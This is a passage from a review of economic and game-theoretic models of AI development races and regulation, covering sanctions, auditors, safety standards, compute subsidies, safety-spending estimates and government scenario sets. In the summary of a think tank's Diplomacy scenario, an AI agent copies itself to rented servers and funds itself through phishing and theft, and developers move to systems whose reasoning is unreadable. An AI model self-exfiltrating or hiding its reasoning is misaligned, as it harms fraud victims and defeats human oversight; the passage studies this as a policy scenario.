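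These sanctions fall on every unsafe developer regardless of the risk. In the low-risk region, powerful sanctions that take few resources to impose suppress fast development that would have left the developers better off, which the paper calls over-regulation. A regulator that knew the risk could avoid sanctioning developers there, but it usually doesn't know, because the effects of a technology become clear only after wide adoption, when control is hard. This is the Collingridge dilemma, from a 1980 book on the control of technology.

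Rewards avoid the problem. In the same paper, safe developers can speed up other safe developers by sharing knowledge or staff, which again slows their own progress. This helps if the boost exceeds the slowdown. With a boost of 3 and a slowdown of 1.5, a rewarder has the advantage over unsafe developers at any risk above 44%, while a safe developer that rewards nobody has it only above 78%. Rewarders stay rare because developers gain more by accepting help than by giving it, but they help ordinary safe developers spread. Rewards do no harm in the low-risk region, but sanctions work at least as well in most of the dilemma region. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high.

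A third approach is to punish only developers that break a promise to work safely. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers may make this promise to each other before the race, and the agreement holds only if both sign. If a signatory then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution, such as the European Union, slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign can cut corners without being punished. When the risk is low, most developers refuse to sign and move fast. At moderate risk, most sign, keep their promise and punish those who don't. At high risk, they work safely without signing.

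At moderate risk, a developer does worse by refusing to sign, because signatories also cut corners when their rival has not signed. A refuser therefore never meets a safe rival and gets 31 instead of 61 in the table above, while two signatories get 51 each, minus the cost of making the agreement. This works for two developers, but in a field of ten, one refusal would release the other nine if the agreement required everyone to sign. Han and colleagues leave agreements among many developers to later research. A voluntary scheme also leaves developers unpunished if they take risks without having promised not to, which is acceptable only if those risks fall mostly on the developers themselves rather than on outsiders.

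### Who makes the regulator do its job?

Penalties don't deter unsafe AI development if regulators don't enforce them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations that each learn which strategies benefit them most. Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, and they save money by not enforcing the rules. In the basic version, regulators that don't enforce the rules therefore always do better than those that do, however large the fines. Users end up adopting unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and otherwise avoid AI altogether.

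Paying regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch can produce cycles. Once enforcement makes developers act safely, regulators have nobody to catch, so they relax and unsafe development returns. Alalawi and colleagues get better results when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, a diligent regulator then nets 3.5 once developers comply, while a lax one nets nothing. If enforcement costs 5, a diligent regulator loses money and the arrangement fails. Testing the most advanced models is expensive, so the paper recommends that governments fund their own testing capacity. Users also need an affordable way to check the AI they use. *Trust or Check?* warns that companies can otherwise shift growing risks onto them.

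Bova and colleagues study private auditors that a government licenses to supervise AI companies. A careful auditor spends 1 more than a careless one and catches unsafe work 60% of the time, while a careless one never catches it. The government can pay auditors a bounty of 1.2 for each catch. Or it can use what the paper calls a vigilant incentive, paying every auditor 1.2 and taking it back from those that miss unsafe work. The auditor's profit depends on how companies behave.

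| Companies are | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row matters most because companies in this model see how careful their auditor is before they decide how to behave. A careful auditor deters them and so never earns a bounty. (In *Trust AI Regulation?*, developers can't see in advance how careful the regulators are, so the bonus leads to cycles rather than a complete collapse.) Under the vigilant scheme, an auditor profits from deterring companies, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of careful work.

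The bottom row shows a weakness. Once companies are safe out of habit, careless auditors earn more than careful ones, and in the simulations some auditors become careless again. The vigilant scheme also needs the government to find out what its auditors missed. If the government learns this only from accidents, the scheme offers little protection against an accident that kills everyone.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

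In Bova and colleagues' model, auditors and companies play a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The modeller solves the game backwards, working out the follower's best reply to every possible move and then picking the leader's best move given those replies. Laufer and colleagues model a longer chain of the same kind, from the regulator to the general-purpose developer to the specialist that adapts the developer's system.

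In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters. The developer brings the system to safety level β₀ and pays β₀². The specialist raises it to β₁ and pays (β₁−β₀)². Buyers pay β₁ for the finished product. Suppose the two firms split this revenue equally. Each extra unit of safety then brings the firm that pays for it only half a unit of revenue, so without regulation each firm adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. The paper's formulas give these results under different minimum standards:

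| Minimum standard | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 on specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 on specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 on specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 on developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
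| 0.50 on developer, 1.00 on specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard of 0.40 on the specialist, which is lower than the safety the product had reached with no rule, makes the product less safe. If the developer does nothing about safety, the specialist must still bring the product up to 0.40 or leave the market, and staying is slightly profitable. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves its whole safety cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises.

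If the firms split the revenue equally, a standard on the specialist alone backfires when it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. A standard just above 0.375 does the most harm, cutting safety by a quarter. Below that range the developer gains nothing by shirking, and above it the standard requires more safety than the market provided without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard on the specialist alone backfires however the firms divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. If the firms can renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit, then under a standard of 0.49 they give the developer about 88% of the revenue and the specialist just breaks even.

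The last row of the table is better for everybody. Each firm earns revenue from the other's safety efforts, so both would like to promise each other more safety, but without a law either could save money by breaking the promise. Standards on both firms make the promise credible, which may be one reason why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. They should want only so much of it, though, because on these numbers neither firm would build anything if the two standards rose above 1 and 2.

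A uniform rule also causes problems when specialists differ. In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a standard applied only to the specialists lowers safety in two of the three uses. Adding a standard for the developer prevents these declines and still makes the least safe use safer.

The result depends on buyers who pay for safety. The developer can only cut back on safety that it was providing voluntarily, so a weak rule does most damage where market demand had already led the developer to invest in safety. If the danger falls on people who never buy the product, the developer has little reason to make that investment, and a weak rule has less to displace. Backfiring is therefore a greater worry for a medical chatbot's bad advice than for an engineered pandemic.

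### Where current laws place the duties

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models and on companies that build systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act gives the European Commission the power to fine providers that break these rules from August 2026. Companies that build high-risk systems have separate duties on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Most of these were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own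 safety laws.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but not specialists who only build on someone else's model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

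Neither law resembles the case that backfires, which is a weak standard on specialists alone. California's law is closest to the row with a standard on the developer only, which raises safety but leaves the developer worse off. Postponing Europe's high-risk duties extends the period in which only the developer has duties, and nothing in the model suggests that this order is harmful. A worse combination would be strict enforcement against European specialists while developers only had to complete paperwork.

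But the comparison is loose because both laws mostly require procedures and disclosure, while in the model firms must meet a measured level of safety and cannot evade it. Two developers could publish equally thorough frameworks even though one's product is much less safe than the other's.

### Should adoption wait until the harms are known?

A regulator can also control how fast a technology spreads. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a promising but possibly dangerous technology sector by sector. Nobody knows at the start whether it will cause a disaster, but confidence that it is safe grows with every year that passes without one. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't give it up again. In this model, it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Firms that don't bear the full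 damage adopt too quickly, and a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but generally isn't enough. If the damage a technology might do grows with its productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

Waiting can provide evidence about whether the technology is dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous and that, if it is, it causes disasters at a rate of 0.2 a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%.

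Waiting also delays the technology's benefits, and regulators may learn less from it than they hoped. Gans (2025) argues in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that regulators discover many harms only through real use, which generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption can be reversed. In the example above, suppose only a tenth of the economy has adopted the technology and disasters are proportionally rarer. The economy is then safer, but regulators learn almost nothing, because five years without a disaster lower the chance that the technology is dangerous only to about 18%.

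The two papers disagree mainly about where the evidence comes from and whether mistakes are reversible. Gans's argument seems strong for biased hiring software, which a company can withdraw. It is much weaker for irreversible harms, because real use would teach us about them only after they had happened. For such harms, the case for delay depends on whether laboratory tests can replace experience from real use.

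### One regulator or several

None of these models includes rival countries with different rules. Laufer and colleagues model a single regulator, and so, in effect, do Acemoglu and Lensman. Bova and colleagues model many auditors under one government. *Trust AI Regulation?* has a population of regulators, but companies can't move from a strict one to a lax one. Alalawi and colleagues call this an essential gap and suggest modelling regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands, where companies migrate to more favourable rules and regulators copy more successful blocs.

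The baseline race gives some idea of what would happen if its two developers were in different countries and each government cared only about its own developer's payoff. At a setback risk of 60%, a government that imposes safety while its rival does not cuts its developer's payoff from 31 to 0.6. Each government would therefore rather not regulate, although both would gain if both did. A rule in only one country would also not make the outcome safer, because the unregulated developer would finish first with the same 60% chance of a setback. Rules in both countries would remove that risk.

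## Can spending on safety make up for a race?

A government cannot regulate a foreign rival's developers, but it can change how much it costs its own developers to be careful or to move fast. It can fund safety research, or make the chips that developers need cheaper or more expensive. Either way, the developers will adjust their own spending, and the effect on safety depends on how they adjust it.

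### Compute prices and the safety tax

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is p = B·Xₚ^β, where Xₚ is the compute spent on performance. Safety is s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ), where Xₛ is the compute spent on safety and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive spending on safety and performance is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute.

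The parameter θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. When θ is high, developers pay a large safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. The safety tax can be negative if only safe products sell, as may be true of self-driving cars.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Winning is worth 1, but a disaster cancels the prize and lowers every developer's payoff by d. In the basic version, a losing developer can also cause a disaster.

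For identical developers, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Cheaper compute lets developers spend more on both safety and performance. If they multiply both kinds of spending by c, the odds of safety are multiplied by c^(α−θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer with 9 to 1 odds of safety quadruples both budgets, which doubles its performance. Its odds improve to 12.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5, but worsen to 6.4 to 1 if θ is 1.5. Developers also change how they divide their compute, but the threshold for θ stays the same.

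So either a tax on chips or a subsidy for them could be the right safety policy. Jensen and colleagues mention evidence that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size, which suggests that α and β may be close. We can infer little about θ from this. Teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is also probably easier than controlling a system more capable than its makers.

### Whom to subsidise

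A government could also charge developers different prices. If it subsidises one heavily enough, the others can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can afford both to win and to be safe. In the model, this can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, but only if the favoured developer wants performance just to beat its rivals. A developer that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake would keep spending on performance. The policy also leaves one developer with all the power.

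The effects of moderate subsidies are less predictable. When the safety tax is fairly high, it is better to subsidise the more productive developer, because a close contest makes both less careful. When the tax is higher still, subsidising nobody is best. When the tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker developer, because falling further behind would make it less careful.

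Making compute cheaper for the more cautious developer can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two developers differ only in how much they would lose in a disaster, with d = 1 for the cautious one and d = 0.5 for the other. With α = β = 0.5, θ = 1.5, A = 10, B = 1 and a compute price of 1, the model's equations give a 12.0% chance of disaster. Halving the cautious developer's compute price raises that chance to 12.4%, while halving the other developer's price raises it only to 12.2%. The cautious developer uses much of its cheaper compute to improve performance, and its rival cuts back on safety to keep up.

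The differences in this example are small, but they go against the intuition that public money should go to the most responsible laboratory. Jensen and colleagues find that this intuition holds more reliably when one developer is much more cautious than the other. For example, if only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer believes that safety is trivially easy, subsidising its competitor is better. These results come from solving the model for many sets of values, which is weaker than a proof, and the developers in the model choose only once.

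### How much is safety worth?

The economist Charles Jones asks instead how much a society should be willing to give up for safety. Society can only accept or refuse the risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), where AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss of life from each year of AI is equivalent to 6% of consumption, while the gain is 10%. Continuing to use AI is worthwhile until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

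How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, society should use AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. At γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should not start, because the expected loss is 12%.

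Longer lives justify accepting a greater risk of extinction than extra wealth does. In a second version of the model, extinction is a one-time gamble. At γ = 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone, or 7.1% even if consumption became infinite. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk from faster growth rises to as much as 29%.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, adds spending on safety. If s is the share of GDP to spend, the best choice satisfies

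s/(1−s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by current consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and consumption is about $56,000 per person a year, so V is about 180. Jones uses a low value of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, or 1.8% of GDP.

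The formula seems to have a mistake in its units, however. The 180 is measured in years of consumption, but the spending has to continue every year until the danger arrives, which takes ten years in the main model. Giving up 1.8% a year for ten years costs 18% of a year's consumption, ten times the cost in the formula. Counting all ten years reduces the answer to about 0.18% of GDP a year.

The same problem appears to affect the main result in the March 2025 version. It assumes a 1% risk. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That costs 1.58 years of GDP per person. But Jones values a life at about 120 years' consumption, after adjusting for age and discounting the future, so a reduction of a third of a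 percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years. Society would be paying about four times what the extra safety was worth.

Solving the same model with the paper's units, and again with the sacrifice counted over all ten years, gives these shares of GDP:

| Extinction risk with no spending | Best annual share, paper's units | Best annual share, ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
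| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Jones also runs ten million simulations with different assumptions and finds an average best share of 8.1%, which would be lower after the same correction. In a survey he cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His broader conclusion holds at those estimates but not at the 1% he treats as the baseline.

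The zeros in the table follow from the assumption that even the first dollar achieves very little, so they do not show that governments should spend nothing. The first few billion dollars of safety research might achieve far more. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A billion dollars is therefore well spent if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 3 in 10 million, before any discounting. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations.

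### What funders spend now

Current spending on AI safety is tiny by comparison. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the world's 2020 spending on making AI less dangerous at $10–50 million. Philanthropy has grown quickly since then. Figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* imply that the grantmaker Longview is on course to direct about $350 million in 2026, up from just over $60 million in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million, which brings the total for the three funders to roughly half a billion dollars.

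Other donors, governments and AI companies add to this. Company spending is especially hard to count, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. But a rough total is enough for the comparison with Jones's figures. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) gives one percent of American GDP as about $290 billion (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). If total safety spending were ten times the half billion, it would still be less than 0.02% of American GDP, about a tenth of even the corrected 0.18%.

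### When does speed reduce risk?

Spending on capability also makes a society richer, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that this can make it safer. The effect depends largely on where the danger comes from. State risk comes from being at a dangerous level of technology. For example, every year in which people can engineer viruses but cannot reliably stop them carries some risk, so reaching better defences sooner helps. Transition risk comes from each advance itself, such as switching on a new kind of AI whose effects nobody knows.

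In their model, the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If progress doubles in speed, society spends half as long at each level, and the total hazard from a given stretch of technology changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). For a stretch that carries a 9.5% chance of catastrophe at normal speed, this gives:

| Source of danger | Chance of catastrophe at double speed |
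|---|---|
| The level of technology (ζ = 0) | 4.9% |
| Each advance, equally dangerous at any speed (ζ = 1) | 9.5% |
| Each advance, more dangerous in a hurry (ζ = 2) | 18.1% |

Stopping technological progress is the safest choice if all the risk comes from new advances, but if the current level of technology carries any lasting risk (state risk), a society that stops there will suffer a catastrophe sooner or later.

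Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let a planner give up consumption for safety. As people get richer, consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so the planner spends nothing on safety at first but spends heavily later. Risk rises and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In their simulation, the annual risk is 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, leaving a 65% chance that humanity never destroys itself. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

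Good policy also makes speed less dangerous when the risk comes from new advances, because the planner responds to faster progress with more precautions. Faster progress then lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), where β here measures how strongly the risk responds to the share of output that society consumes. With the values in the simulation, the limit is 5 instead of 1. But the higher limit applies only after society has begun to give up consumption for safety, which in the simulation is still 25 years away. It also assumes that one precaution can cover many experiments at once, which is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases but not of protective equipment in each laboratory.

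Policy may not respond in this way. In one example, the measures that reduce risk improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then reduce humanity's chance of survival to zero. A race might have a similar effect. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, one commenter objects that fear of being conquered can drive a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* also says a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling.

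The latest version, from December 2025, concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high (Trammell and Aschenbrenner). The business newsletter 2PM takes this to mean that danger is something to outrun. Yet 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) also quotes a passage warning that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The argument is also about speeding up all technology together, so it does not support racing to build AI in particular. The 2024 version notes that it may be much better to speed up vaccines and discourage the engineering of viruses.

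For advanced AI, the balance probably differs from one danger to another. A criminal's access to a model that can help design weapons is a state risk, and better defences would end it sooner. Loss of control over a new system is closer to a transition risk, and ζ is probably above 1 if a race leaves less time to test each system. A government worried mainly about loss of control therefore has little reason to support faster AI development on these grounds.

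### A lead that does not last

Private investment in capability might still help by putting a careful developer ahead for a while. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. Each year, better chips and algorithms multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 for both developers, and the leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6.

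Gundlach and colleagues measure a model's quality by loss, its average error in predicting text. Loss equals 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155), where C is effective compute, so each doubling of compute brings a smaller improvement. The leader's advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and falls to 44% of its peak by year ten. They call the period when this advantage is large a governance window, during which trusted organisations could study powerful models and design safety procedures before everyone has access to the models.

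As long as the leader keeps increasing its spending at this rate, its lead in time grows even as its lead in quality shrinks. By the same formulas, $1,000 buys the equivalent of the leader's year-five model in about year 9.7, but the equivalent of its year-ten model only in about year 19. Safety researchers therefore get more time with each new level of capability before it spreads. Once it has spread, rules that apply only to developers with enormous computing budgets no longer cover everyone who has a dangerous model.

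However, this lead is only over people with little money. A rival that invests as much as the leader is not behind, and the leader may have to use the window to race against it. The window also lets a small group accumulate power.

The forecast could be wrong. It assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text, while newer methods let them learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. A small difference in quality may also decide who wins a contest such as one between hackers and defenders. The evidence so far is mixed. The best models at a given running cost have been catching up with the frontier, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap between small models and the best overall seems to be constant or growing.

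### Does money buy safety at a known rate?

Jones's effectiveness parameter, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP on safety would eliminate. His simulations vary it from 0 to 0.99. With the sacrifice counted over ten years and his other parameters at their baseline values, spending on safety becomes worthwhile at an extinction risk of 7.3% when ξ is 0.2, 2.4% when it is 0.5 and 1.0% when it is 0.8. Values within the simulated range could settle the argument either way, and no experiment has measured ξ.

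Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a stronger assumption, that a society can always reduce the risk if it stops raising its living standards and spends all further growth on safety. If new technology creates danger faster than this spending can reduce it, catastrophe is unavoidable in their model unless consumption falls to zero. Gundlach and colleagues show how much time a lead might give safety researchers, but they don't estimate how much the researchers could reduce the risk.

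Developers may respond to an improvement in safety research in ways that partly offset its benefit. For example, public research might double A in the model by Jensen and colleagues, so that the same spending brings twice the odds of safety. In this example, there are two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, d = 1 and B = 1, and A is initially 10.

| | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Before the research | 16.7% |
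| After it, if developers kept their budgets unchanged | 8.9% |
| After it, if they had to keep up their safety spending | 10.7% |
| After it, if they choose freely | 11.9% |

If both developers are free to choose, they cut their safety spending by about a quarter and increase their performance spending by 40%, which loses nearly two-fifths of the possible gain. A rule against cutting safety budgets recovers only part of this loss, because the developers still build more capable systems, which are harder to make safe. A safety standard for the finished system would leave them less room to do this, if a regulator could measure that safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer developers cheap compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

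## What do official scenarios and economic simulations say about rules, investment and openness?

Governments and international organisations also plan for AI using written scenarios and large economic models like those they use for trade and budgets. Unlike the race models, most of these don't represent rivals who respond to one another's moves, but they do cover jobs, trade and poorer countries, which the race models leave out.

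### How analysts build a set of futures

The simplest method gives two uncertain factors two outcomes each, which makes four futures. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) does this with the pace of AI progress and the readiness of workers. Each further factor with two outcomes doubles the number of futures, so five factors give 32 and nine give 512. That is too many to read, and some of them are inconsistent. Analysts who want more than two factors therefore often use morphological analysis, in which they compare the outcomes with one another and discard any future with an implausible combination.

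The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that the office first built in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team chose five factors that seemed both important and uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 possible futures. Ruling out implausible combinations left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the June 2026 update, the team separated job losses from adoption, making six factors, and scored each from 1 to 5.

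| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Distribution is high when many companies and countries compete at the frontier and the public can afford the best systems. Security is high when AI does what its operators intend and misuse is limited. The scores are relative to what the team considers plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than in 2026, and even a cooperation score of 5 includes strategic rivalry.

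The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. Automated AI research, for example, counts as achieved if AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster. CFG then discarded implausible pairs and triplets of answers and grouped the remaining combinations. After feedback from 20 experts, it published five scenarios with two endings each.

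CFG assumes that the United States and China would not start an all-out AI arms race before AI could automate AI research. Applied strictly, this rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But in the trust-dilemma models, governments race because of what they expect a rival to gain, so a race could start much earlier. CFG also leaves out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) cause no large-scale misuse. It doesn't consider these futures unlikely, but it wanted to focus on misuse and keep the set small. A policymaker using the set to judge a ban on such models would therefore see no future in which the ban was unnecessary.

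The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) defines four scenarios by AI's abilities alone, with progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. It draws on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, and concludes that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four.

That conclusion was soon out of date. In the slowing scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. According to the Government Office for Science, by February 2026 the best models could already complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a success rate of around 50%. Two years earlier, the figure was about 4 minutes. The British scenarios, published four months after the OECD's, include none in which progress stalls.

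None of these scenario sets includes probabilities. They can still be used to find a plan's weak points, but an expensive policy that helps in only one future is hard to judge without knowing how likely that future is. An official can look for a policy that does acceptably well in all five British scenarios, but cannot tell how much is worth spending to be safe in the Take-Off scenario.

### Testing policies against a fixed future

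The British scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new. Officials then add a policy and ask how it would perform in each future, which the Government Office for Science calls stress testing. They can also choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, a method called backcasting.

A subsidy for British data centres, for example, looks clearly useful in only two of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In both, AI progress continues at roughly its recent pace. Organisations in Augmented Growth have to ration their use of AI for lack of compute, and in Transformation Economy the UK has to rent compute from the rest of Europe while profits flow abroad. The subsidy would achieve little in Slow Burn, where a shortage of compute isn't what limits adoption and the AI market slumps in 2028. In Open Frontier, most businesses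 get by with cheaper models that need less compute. In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the best systems, so extra British data centres would not give the UK access any sooner.

A stress test like this treats policy as a response to events, not as a cause of them. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute changes how much developers spend on safety, but a stress test has no step that could capture this effect. The omission may not matter much for a British subsidy, because the UK has little influence over how fast AI advances worldwide. The method would be far more misleading for the US or Chinese government, whose own choices help determine which scenario occurs. And if each department tests only its own policy, nobody finds out whether two policies are complements or substitutes.

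The British scenarios don't entirely exclude British policy, either. In Augmented Growth, which has the highest security score, the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on shared safety standards. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so this scenario already includes a British policy decision. Other governments make policy in all the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the United States has brought its leading companies into a partnership with the state, and China has nationalised its AI sector.

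The set also has no scenario that shows what close cooperation would achieve if AI advanced very fast, which supporters of a treaty would most want to examine. The highest capability score appears only once, alongside the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy allow a comparison at medium capability. Cooperation falls from 5 in the first to 1 in the second, but security falls only from 5 to 4 because technical research makes AI fairly safe in both. The larger difference is economic. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth, while only half of displaced workers find new jobs in Transformation Economy. These scores and outcomes are the writers' judgements, so they aren't evidence that cooperation matters little for safety, though an official who relied on them could easily get that impression.

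One of CFG's nine factors is international policy, defined as a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models, signed by at least 20 countries or regions including the United States, the EU and China. The Diplomacy scenario in CFG's *The future of AI* shows its effects most clearly. In 2027, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft. Governments respond by pooling money for alignment research. In 2029, the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, although both continue to develop them internally.

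Both endings start from this agreement. In "Licensed utopia", researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems and then find a reliable way to prevent it. A treaty follows in late 2031 that requires companies to hold licences, which come with inspections and a 25% tax on AI. Companies may build only up to a capability limit, which the member countries review every year. The members share the revenue according to population and development needs, and world economic growth eventually reaches 7% a year. In "Unstable pause", developers switch to systems that no longer reason in readable text, and alignment research falls behind.

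The endings differ mostly because of luck in research. The treaty comes only after scientists have solved the hardest technical problem, so the story can't show whether a treaty would help to solve it. The 2029 agreement bans the release of new AI models, so safety institutes and universities outside the United States can't study the systems they are trying to make safe. The equations in other policy models leave out this side effect. Public research money and a ban on release might each reduce risk, but in this story the ban makes the money less effective.

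### What the IMF model counts as policy

Economic simulations allow cleaner comparisons, because an analyst can change one input and hold the others still. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, use the International Monetary Fund's model of the world economy, in which households save, firms invest and regions trade with one another. AI enters as a rise in productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They calculate it for each region as follows:

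region's gain = benchmark country's gain × (region's preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark's preparedness × exposure) × access

Exposure is the share of employment in occupations that AI is most likely to affect, whether it helps the workers or replaces them. Preparedness is an IMF index from 0 to 1 that covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Access is 1 if a region can obtain AI chips, data and software freely. These are the rises in GDP after ten years with full access everywhere:

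| Region | High productivity gain | Low productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging Asia and others | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| World | nearly 4% | 1.3% |

The choice between the two columns matters more than any policy in the paper, and it reflects a dispute among economists. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI will be profitable in 4.6% of tasks and save 27% of labour costs in those tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 30% of tasks and savings of 40%. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.2% for Acemoglu and 12% for Aghion and Bunel. Their published estimates of the ten-year productivity gain, 0.7% and 6.8%, are a little under three-fifths of those products,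 presumably because labour is only part of firms' costs. Most of the tenfold gap comes from the share of tasks. Cerutti and colleagues use 1.5% and 4.3% for the United States, both between these estimates.

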